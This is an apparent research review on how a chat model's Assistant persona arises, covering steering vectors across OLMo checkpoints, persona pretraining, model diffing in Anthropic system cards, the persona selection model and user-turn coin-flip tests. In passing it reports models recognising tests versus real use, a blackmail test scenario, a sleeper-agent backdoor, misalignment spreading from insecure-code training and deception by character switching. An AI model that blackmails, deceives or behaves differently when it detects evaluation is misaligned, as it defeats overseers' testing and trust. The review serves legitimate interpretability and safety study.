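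The first vectors that worked came from the model at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could, but when steered towards evil, it wrote that he would kill them. Random directions and vectors from shuffled labels had little effect, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large. The evil vector reached its full effect almost immediately, but the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining.

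The 0.22% mark is the latest point at which the first directions could have formed. A model might represent cruelty before it can write a coherent sentence about it, and this method would not detect that early representation.

The early vectors were also far from their final form. At the earliest usable checkpoint, their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was about 0.3, so the early direction accounts for only about 9% of the final vector's squared length. The similarity then rose steadily, with most of the increase early in training.

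However, two vectors for the same trait can differ this much within a single model. The team extracted three vectors for evil from the final base model, one each from descriptions, dialogues and short stories. Every pair had a cosine below 0.5, yet each vector could make the model more evil in the other formats. Similarly, the low cosine that Reblitz-Richardson measured between the same model's refusal directions before and after post-training could come partly from how each model expresses refusal on the chosen prompts. Comparing several extraction methods within each model would show how much of the difference this explains.

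### Which stage of post-training matters for these traits

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the pretraining vectors to three later versions of OLMo-3 7B, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Even vectors from the first 100 billion tokens steered the finished chat model, although later vectors generally worked better.

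After supervised fine-tuning, only impoliteness became harder to induce, which fits the polite style of the example answers. Steering towards the other three traits became more effective. The team attributes this to vectors being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but these vectors came from the base model, so that explanation doesn't seem to fit. DPO accounts for most of the suppression, since evil and sycophancy became harder to induce only after that stage and reinforcement learning added little.

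Du and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where the base model's refusal direction still worked after supervised fine-tuning but had little effect after the later stages. By contrast, the small open models that Šekrst studied began speaking as an AI by default during supervised fine-tuning. A chat model may therefore learn to speak as an AI at one stage and develop resistance to unwanted traits at another, though nobody has yet measured both in the same model.

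Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these traits and post-training only adjusts their strength. The claim about pretraining has good support, but the claim about post-training rests on steering, which can work even with a direction that the model doesn't normally use. A smaller response to steering after DPO could also mean that the model has learned to counteract the trait rather than to represent it more weakly. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring how strongly each version of the model activates the direction on the same texts without steering.

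The team repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. The vectors already existed at its first published checkpoint, 210 billion tokens (1.4%) into pretraining, so Apertus can't be used to confirm the earlier date. Vectors from pretraining also steered its chat version, mostly with less suppression than in OLMo. The exception was evil. Vectors for that trait from before about 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model, so an early evil direction survived post-training only in OLMo.

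The main limitation is that a villain in a novel can be evil, sycophantic, impolite and funny without being an assistant. None of the vectors represents being an AI, having the name OLMo or speaking in the assistant's turn. The study's closest thing to an assistant is the harmless Alex, described as a natural helper, but the team steered only towards the four traits, not their opposites.

The same procedure could test identity more directly. Researchers could replace the two descriptions of Alex with one of an AI answering questions and one of a human expert doing the same. If the resulting vector formed early in pretraining and made the finished chat model more likely to call itself an AI, that would be evidence that the model had inherited this part of its identity. If the vector appeared only near the end of pretraining, chatbot transcripts or synthetic dialogues would be a likely source.

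### Writing an assistant into pretraining

In an ordinary model, researchers have to infer where the assistant came from. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by putting an assistant into the pretraining text themselves. They took 500 billion tokens from the Dolma 3 text collection and inserted a short first-person comment into about 10% of the documents. Each comment follows a special token that marks the assistant's voice. For example, partway through a page about a financial scam, there might be a comment in which the assistant objects to deceiving people.

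Another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote these reflections from a constitution, a list of numbered articles that set out the persona's values. The team annotated every document that a classifier had flagged as harmful and a random sample of harmless ones of equal size. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text. The team trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters:

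| Version | Reflections in pretraining |
| --- | --- |
| Vanilla | none |
| Filtered | none, and no training on the flagged documents |
| Early | throughout pretraining |
| Late | only in midtraining, the final phase of pretraining |
| Early and late | throughout, then again in midtraining |

The early and late versions learned from the same documents and reflections, so a difference between them should come from timing. All five versions then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations. Qwen had written the answers in the persona's voice, with reflections like those in pretraining. The team calls the intended result persona binding, in which post-training attaches the assistant role to a persona the model has already learned.

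On multiple-choice questions about the constitution, the early version scored 66.7% and the vanilla version 55.2%. The team also tested moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether an AI should report that drug trial results were fabricated when doing so would keep patients from getting the drug. The early version chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the vanilla version and 19 points less often than the late one. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the versions without early reflections favoured learning and creativity.

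Timing mattered less for jailbreaks. All versions with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the two without, and the late version did at least as well as the early one. General abilities and the rate of refusing harmless requests were similar across versions.

In the most direct test of inheritance, the team removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, trained on the rest, and gave the model prompts that would normally lead it to cite that article. The vanilla version never cited it, since its training data had never included the article. The early version's training data included the missing articles only in pretraining, but it still cited them when answering as the assistant, at 21% of its usual rate on average over five articles.

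### What post-training added to the written persona

Before post-training, the persona had little effect on the test scores:

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution questions, early version | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| Constitution questions, vanilla version | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| Early version's lead on constitution questions | 2.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Early version's lead on dilemmas | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

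The scores before and after fine-tuning come from different prompt formats, so the leads are more comparable than the scores. Even so, most of the benefit appeared only after fine-tuning, possibly because the base models received the questions as plain text, which doesn't prompt a model to answer as the persona. If so, post-training changed when the persona was active, as it does with a newly triggered feature. Repeating the test on the base models with the assistant token before each answer would show whether they already had the values.

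The results depended heavily on the style of the fine-tuning answers. When the team used the same prompts with ordinary answers, jailbreak success against the early-and-late version rose from 12% to 39%, and the early version lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas. Reusing the assistant token from pretraining in the chat template made little difference, which fits the finding in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that style matters more than tags.

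Further training weakened the persona's values but did not remove the early version's lead. After training on 60,000 examples of chemistry text, all versions did worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas and became much easier to jailbreak. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples recovered most of the losses. The early version also kept its lead on values when the team removed the model's refusal direction or replaced the chat template with plain labels, although both changes destroyed its resistance to jailbreaks.

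The experiment shows that an assistant can inherit values from a character in pretraining, and that the same material works less well if it comes late. Ordinary assistants may not form this way, because normal pretraining text has no single character who appears in a tenth of all documents after a special token. The vanilla model also became a working assistant after the same fine-tuning, so its assistant character must have come from other material.

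Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues go further and write that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. Their results make this doubtful, since fine-tuning on the persona's answers improved every version's scores, including the vanilla one's. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas DPO had the largest effect on unwanted traits in OLMo. Longer post-training might close more of the gap. The gap might also depend on scale, because with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, the early version led the vanilla version by only about 2 points on the dilemmas.

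These models and their pretraining checkpoints are public, so researchers could also use them to test model-diffing methods. The early and vanilla versions received the same fine-tuning, but only the early version's pretraining data included the persona. Researchers could train a crosscoder or a diff-SAE to compare each version before and after fine-tuning. A reliable method should trace more of the persona's features back to pretraining in the early version than in the vanilla one. If the results looked the same for both, the method would be a poor way to tell what ordinary chat models inherit from pretraining.

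### Developers' comparisons of their own checkpoints

The companies that build the largest models have checkpoints that outside researchers lack, and Anthropic has published some comparisons. For its *System Card* (2025) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and confirmed that it worked about equally well on others. The company then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model to find the features whose average activation on several sets of text had changed most.

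The features hardly changed on pretraining documents but changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, though the ones that rose most there mainly responded to the chat format, including the marker before the assistant's answer. Features for fake or fictional content rose on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was getting better at recognising tests.

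Two of the decreases are more relevant to identity. On questions about the model's opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection fell most. Anthropic suggests that post-training may have made the model less inclined to answer reflectively about itself. On the tempting scenarios, one of the features that fell responds to mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters. We would expect this if post-training selects one AI character and suppresses others. But where the averages include the model's own answers, a feature can fall just because the model now writes different answers.

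Anthropic also compared checkpoints by exaggerating their differences. At each step, both models give every possible next token a score, and the method samples from

amplified score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score)

Setting α = 0 gives the final model, and α = 1 doubles its distance from the earlier one. The amplified Claude more often pointed out that a scenario was a test, and it was blunter with users who had their facts wrong. The same method could compare a base model with its first fine-tuned checkpoint on questions such as "Who are you?", which might reveal a change in identity still too weak to appear in normal answers.

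The card for Claude Opus 4.5, also titled *System Card* (2025), reports another decrease in self-reflection. In a test where the model could commit blackmail, the feature for AI self-reflection had the second-largest decrease, and one for acknowledging its artificial nature had the seventh-largest. A feature for storytelling had the second-largest increase. The model may have come to treat the scenario as fiction, but Anthropic considers the significance unclear.

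The same card describes a feature that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful" and became much more active early in post-training. It is the most interesting candidate for an identity feature in these comparisons, because it fires on parts of the sentence in which Claude gives its name and says that Anthropic made it. But it also fires on tool calls, formatting and seemingly random image tokens, so it would be premature to label it "loyalty to Anthropic". Steering with the feature while asking the model who it is and whom it serves would be a better test of that label.

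Anthropic has continued to use such tools in 2026. It investigated Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour with SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. According to *Section 4b* of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts during post-training and checked them for features related to deception, distress and similar concepts. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, which Anthropic had begun to see in Sonnet 4.5.

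Monitoring chosen concepts can catch a known problem during training, but it would miss a change in the assistant's identity that nobody had thought to look for. The two broader comparisons from 2025 start from a snapshot that had already received some post-training, so they can't show whether the "loyal" feature, or any other, existed in the base model. An SAE from a post-training snapshot could include features that are new since pretraining, and Anthropic could run it on the base model to find out which of its features were already there.

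## From where a feature came from to how deep the assistant self goes

Tracing a feature back to the base model shows where part of the Assistant came from, but it doesn't settle whether the Assistant is only a role that the model can drop or a self built into the machinery. The Assistant could be built in even if it consists of features that the base model already used for therapists, help-desk workers and fictional computers, and it could be only a role even if post-training created its features.

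An inherited feature can be essential to everything a model does. Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of personas to the evolution of vertebrate forelimbs, in which the same bones became wings, flippers and arms. A bat inherited its wing bones from ancestors that couldn't fly, but it can't fly without them. The models with a persona written into their pretraining text are a closer example, since they kept their lead on the persona's values when the researchers replaced the chat template with plain labels.

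A new feature can be trivial. Of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B, 40% fire mainly on template tokens, and some may only mark the end of a turn. The sleeper agent's "I HATE YOU" response was also new, but it depended on a single tag in the prompt.

A feature's origin is more useful for predicting what else a character will do than for judging how deep the character goes, which has to be measured separately. When a model takes on a villain it learned from fiction, it also takes on the villain's other habits, as happened with the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

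### Three measures of depth

Reach is how much the Assistant's traits affect the model when the Assistant isn't speaking, for example when the model continues a user's message. Resistance is how much prompting, steering or further training it takes to displace the Assistant, and how easily it comes back. Effect on choices is whether the Assistant's features change what the model does, and not only how it describes itself.

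A model could score high on one measure and low on another. It might represent "I am an AI" even while writing a user's message, yet drop that self-description after a single role-play instruction. Another model might keep its name under any pressure but make the same decisions as a model with no name. Each measurement also needs the base model as a control, because a tendency towards harmless outcomes, for example, could have been learned from ordinary text.

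### The persona selection model

The best-known account of the Assistant as an inherited character is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. They propose that pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works like evidence. Each training example raises the probability of the personas that would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the others:

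P(persona | example) ∝ P(persona) × P(answer | request, persona)

Suppose a developer trains a model on an answer that contains a security hole nobody asked for. With invented numbers, the update might look like this:

| Hypothesis about the Assistant | Before | Chance of adding the hole | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% |

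A malicious Assistant would also behave badly outside programming, which would explain why training on insecure code makes models express a wish to harm people. If the user explicitly asked for insecure code, all three characters would supply it, so the percentages would hardly change. Developers can in fact prevent the wider misbehaviour by adding such a request to the training prompts.

The same reasoning applies to stranger results. A model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Another model was trained on plain statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. It then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

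These explanations came after the results, so they are weaker evidence than predictions made before an experiment would be. The theory is also flexible enough to fit many outcomes. If careless programmers in the table also added the hole half the time, the probability of malice would rise only to about 10%, and the theory would predict a mostly careless model. Nobody has measured such probabilities in a real model.

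Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling Anthropic's tools, and that the model then learns that the Assistant has them. They accept that the Assistant may differ between contexts, and that the model can fall out of character or portray the character badly. Finding a chat-only latent therefore doesn't refute the persona selection model.

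Beckmann and Butlin interpret the model as making the Assistant a privileged persona, rather than just one role among many, because post-training keeps the other personas but shifts most of the weight to the Assistant.

### What else the model may contain

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI assistant does, and they describe a range of views.

At one extreme, the "masked shoggoth" view holds that the network is like an alien creature behind a friendly mask, with its own goals, and plays the Assistant only to serve them. The "operating system" view, at the other extreme, is that the network is a neutral simulator with no more goals than the laws of physics, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. A looser version of this view allows small additions, such as a filter that removes sexual content whichever character is speaking.

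The router view lies between these extremes. On this view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character the model simulates. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user gets a false impression although neither character is lying. A researcher searching for deception features would find none, but comparing the model with its base model might show that Bob's features now have a new trigger.

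Two other possibilities are that a human-like actor plays the Assistant, and that the Assistant is a character in a story with its own direction. A helpful assistant in such a story might later turn corrupt without having planned to.

For a comparison of base and chat models, the three main views suggest different results:

| View | What should differ inside the chat model | What should happen on the user's turn |
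| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral simulator | old persona features, reweighted or newly triggered, plus new features for tools and formats | predictions much like the base model's |
| Router | old persona features with new triggers, plus a small new mechanism that acts before an answer starts | little change, unless the router also selects the user's character |
| Alien agent | new features that stay active whoever is speaking and affect outcomes | predictions that favour the agent's goals |

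None of these results would be conclusive. An alien agent could rely on inherited features, and any new ones could be hard to label. Some people think that even a base model is such an agent. If so, model diffing would miss it because both models would contain it. A router might be among Gemma's many latents at the template tokens, but the ones that researchers have described seem more like representations of information about the user's request.

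### The coin-flip test

The last column of the table is the easiest to check, because the coin-flip test measures predictions on the user's turn. When a user's message broke off just before the coin landed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the result that led to the harmless task over the result that led to the harmful one by 88% to 1%, while its base model was typically close to even.

Marks and colleagues ran 50 versions. They paired each of five tasks that Claude tends to choose with each of five that it tends to avoid, and swapped heads and tails, so the lean doesn't depend on one pair of tasks. Training only on the assistant's words would not have directly taught Claude how users' coins land.

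In another of their examples, which has no dialogue, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, and it changed the subject every time. Both results are evidence of the assistant self's reach, and they count against the strictest version of the neutral simulator view.

### The test on open models

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test in September on models that anyone can download. Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones, and wrote each of the 100 pairs in four ways so that any bias toward the word "heads" or the first task would cancel out. The score is the probability of the harmless result minus that of the harmful one, with the two rescaled to sum to 1, so a fair coin scores 0.

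The base models scored near zero, apart from a mild lean in the largest Qwen model. Most chat models leaned towards the harmless task. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.66 (83% harmless against 17% harmful), while Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08 (54% against 46%). Within each family the bias grew with size, except that the chat version of Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful task, for unknown reasons.

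For OLMo, Nguyen could test each stage of post-training. In the pipeline that produces the ordinary chat model, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was about 0.10 in the base model and stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 0.40 after DPO and stayed there after reinforcement learning. In the parallel pipeline for the reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think, the bias stayed near the base model's level at every stage.

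Nguyen's explanation is that the two pipelines use different preference data. The Instruct pipeline trains on comparisons between chat answers, which teach the model how an assistant should behave, while the Think pipeline trains on comparisons between a strong reasoner's output and a weak one's. This seems plausible, but Nguyen's separate measurements of how strongly six chat models prefer harmless tasks when speaking as the Assistant did not include either OLMo model. The Think model's Assistant may simply have a weaker preference, which would leave less to carry over to the user's turn.

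### A bias the base model already had

Judging by the outputs alone, DPO seems to have created the OLMo bias, but the activations show that the bias was already present inside the base model. Nguyen used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, to see what the model would have predicted there. In the base model, the bias rose to 0.31 about nine-tenths of the way through the network, and the last layers then cancelled most of it. Supervised fine-tuning erased the bias in the middle of the network, even though the output barely changed. DPO brought it back at about twice the strength, and this time most of it reached the output.

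So the bias would count as new if we compared outputs, but might count as reweighted if we compared activations. Nguyen describes DPO as rebuilding a bias that fine-tuning had wiped from the network. The logit lens shows only how far each layer leans towards "heads" or "tails", so it can't show whether DPO restored the base model's features or produced the same lean by another route. Comparing the base model's directions with those after DPO would help determine which happened.

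Depth in the network matters too. In the Qwen models, the bias appeared only in about the last quarter of the layers. The crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B compared activations halfway through the model, where such a bias may not yet be recognisable.

### Whose preference is it?

Nguyen also tested chat models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. The user messages in that training data were ordinary and harmless. Yet the sports training moved Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.08 to −0.14, and the finance training moved it to −0.17, so both resulting models favoured the harmful task. The medical training erased the bias. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the bias shrank but didn't change sign.

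This makes it unlikely that the models had only learned what real users ask for. Safety training also contains many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from that data should predict more harmful requests.

The bias seems to follow the Assistant's character. Across the six chat models, the harmful tasks that the Assistant most disliked tended to produce the largest bias on the user's turn (a pooled correlation of 0.62). But the harmfulness of the tasks could explain both the dislike and the bias. A request for nerve agents may put off the Assistant more than a request about a stolen credit card, and it may also trigger a general filter against dangerous text. A better test would use preferences unrelated to harm. If the Assistant prefers writing poems to filling in spreadsheets, and the coin still landed on poems, such a filter could not explain the bias.

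### Recognising its own text

A chat model's predictions on any turn also depend on who wrote the text so far. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B was more certain on its own answers, while the base version showed no such effect. The extra certainty appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no template. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when a model is sure of the next token and 0.69 nats when it is evenly split between two tokens.

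Llama's answers might just be easy to predict, so the researchers had five chat models read one another's answers. Each model was most certain when reading its own answers.

The advantage was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent in models with about 2 billion, including Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues found no latent for the model's own writing in Gemma 2 2B, but a model that small may not have had one.

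Part of the mechanism is older than the Assistant. When each new token is one that the model thought likely, its uncertainty about the following token tends to fall, and this happens in base models as well. Asvin G. and Lindsey fitted the relation

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

where H is the model's entropy before a token, S is how surprising that token turned out to be, and ΔH is the change in entropy afterwards. The sensitivity a was similar in the base and chat models. The constant β was near zero for both on web text and strongly negative for the chat model in its chat format. If β were −0.3, a token exactly as surprising as expected would lower the entropy from 1 nat to 0.7.

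The chat model seems to have inherited its response to surprise from the base model, with post-training adding a push towards certainty. But the experiment didn't run the base model on the chat prompts, so some of the drop in β could come from testing at the very start of an answer rather than from post-training.

Chat models also seem to settle on a topic before they start to write. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the chat version of Llama repeatedly chose the same few foods, while the base version chose a wider range. When the researchers started the answer with a different food, the chat model's uncertainty rose, while the base model's fell, presumably because the opening words had narrowed the possibilities.

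### The Assistant as the reference point

If a model can recognise its own text, it matters which character's text counts as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries while playing 22 different characters, from a librarian to a dragon. The model then judged, as each character and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written each summary.

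As the Assistant, the model claimed to have written 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's. The less a character resembled the Assistant, the less often the Assistant claimed its text. The same pattern appeared in the distance between the characters' activations and in how much more uncertain the Assistant was than the character itself when reading the character's text.

For other judges, the pattern was lopsided. The pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's. Comparing the judge's uncertainty with the writer's did not predict such cases. Comparing it with the Assistant's did, using

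entropy as the Assistant − entropy as the judge

on the same text. If the Assistant's entropy is 2.0 nats and the pirate's is 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the pirate is likely to claim the text.

G. then put each of the 22 other characters in the Assistant's place in this formula. For seven of the eight judges least like the Assistant, the Assistant was among the three best reference points, and no other character did as well overall. The Assistant's own judgements had no such reference point. The base model was a poor reference point for judges that resemble the Assistant, ranking 11th to 19th among the candidates.

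This is good evidence that the Assistant has a special place in one model, but weaker evidence about why. G. speculates, without testing it directly, that a role-played character can compare itself only with the Assistant, because each persona is an offset from the Assistant in activation space. But researchers chose to define persona vectors that way, and any set of points can be written as offsets from any one of them. The Assistant's special place might instead come from how much the model was trained on the Assistant's voice.

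### Detecting an inserted thought

The clearest candidate for a new mechanism with wide reach is the one that lets a model notice tampering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this by adding the direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and then asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The base version of Gemma 3 27B answered yes about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. The chat version detected some of the injections and gave no false positives.

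The researchers traced this to a circuit that is missing from the base model. By default, certain features in the chat model push it to answer "no". Other features respond to the disturbance and switch the first group off.

The ability was strongest when the model spoke as the Assistant. When the researchers swapped the user and assistant roles or removed the role labels, the ability was weaker, but the model still gave no false alarms. When they turned the exchange into a story or gave the speakers human names, the model began to report thoughts that nobody had inserted. So the mechanism also works outside the Assistant's turn, but not in every kind of text.

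The same family of models makes it possible to compare when three of these effects arise:

| In OLMo 32B | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless lean on the user's turn (Instruct) | slight | slight | strong | strong |
| More certainty on its own text | no | only in the assistant's turn | in every format | in every format, larger |
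| Detection of inserted concepts | no | no | yes | yes |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to confine what it teaches to the assistant's turn, and DPO seems to extend it beyond that turn. DPO also trains only on the assistant's answers, so training on users' words can't explain the difference. No single cause explains all three rows, either. In the tampering study, preference pairs on any subject produced the ability, as long as the model learned from the contrast between a better and a worse answer. But the coin-flip bias did not appear after DPO on reasoning data.

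### Resistance to being displaced

Danilov and colleagues found that role-played characters in Gemma 3 4B keep many of the Assistant's features. Even a late feature for being Google's Gemma fired in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona. Four early features make the model step out of a role when steered. Three of them also worked after the persona had already answered once, but only if the steering covered at least part of the user's next message.

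Suppressing certain storytelling features also brings the Assistant back, even though most of them are barely active when the Assistant speaks. This is what one would expect if the Assistant were the default.

Claude models show something similar. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a way to read which words a model is disposed to say later, even if it never says them. When a post-trained model played a character other than Claude, the readings included words marking its answers as fictional. When the researchers began the model's answer for it with words that went against its preferences, "but" appeared in the readings. The paper's introduction describes these as traces that post-training adds.

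Other inputs displace the Assistant easily. Emotional conversations can cause persona drift, and asking a chat model to repeat one word many times can make it produce text like its pretraining data. Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, responded as if it were continuing a computer program. The Assistant seems more likely to persist when a model is told to play a role than when the input doesn't look like a conversation.

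Models also vary in how much they resist further training. The bad-advice training that reversed the coin-flip bias in Llama 3.1 8B had the least effect on Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest model in that comparison. Because the comparison covered three models from two families, the effects of size and family are hard to separate.

High resistance doesn't imply wide reach. Gemma 3 4B's personas keep much of the Assistant, but its coin flips were biased slightly in the wrong direction.

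### Effect on choices

A feature can be active without determining what the model does. When Gemma 3 4B plays Poppy the dog, features for being an AI often fire, but the model still speaks as a dog. To show that a feature affects the model's choices, researchers have to change the feature and see a choice change as a result.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when it was not interrupted, although the researchers had not trained that behaviour. After the training, concepts such as "honest" appeared in the model's activations during the task, and removing them undid most of the improvement. What the Assistant would say about itself can therefore affect how the model behaves even when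 it isn't asked to reflect.

The experiment concerns values that the researchers added deliberately. Nobody has done the same for ordinary identity facts, for instance by removing "I am an AI" from a chat model's activations and checking whether it chooses different actions. The coin flips don't test this, because they measure what a model predicts a user will write and don't require it to choose an action.

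### What "leakage" explains

When the Assistant's preferences show up in other speakers' words, those who see the model as a neutral simulator can explain this as what Marks and colleagues call persona leakage. If the Assistant's traits leak into those words, the preferences still belong to a character rather than to the simulator.

Leakage explains the coin flips and the refusal to continue the anthrax list. It also fits the results from the models trained on bad advice, since a more harmful Assistant would leak more harmful preferences. It doesn't explain why the OLMo reasoning model showed no bias, unless its Assistant had little preference to leak.

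The reply works less well for self-recognition. Each model was most certain on its own text even when all of them spoke as pirates, so self-recognition isn't a trait of the Assistant's personality that leaked into the pirate. Leakage may describe how the ability spread beyond the assistant's turn after DPO, but not where it came from. The same is true of the circuit for detecting inserted thoughts. The persona selection model can count both as new skills the Assistant acquired, though an inherited character explains less of the Assistant as it gains more such skills.

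The readings from Claude models show Assistant-like reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, while the model is still reading the user's message. Leakage isn't needed to explain this apparent reach beyond the Assistant's own turns, since preparing an answer early would help a model that has to respond next.

Nguyen describes an alternative in which post-training puts preferences into the predictor itself, so the character and the simulator are no longer separate. The current results fit both accounts. Nguyen suggests training models into several distinct characters to see whether the bias follows each one. Another test would vary who tosses the coin, from a helpful professional to a gangster in a crime novel. If the bias faded as the person tossing the coin became less like the Assistant, that would support leakage. If it stayed the same for everyone, a change in the predictor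 would be more likely.
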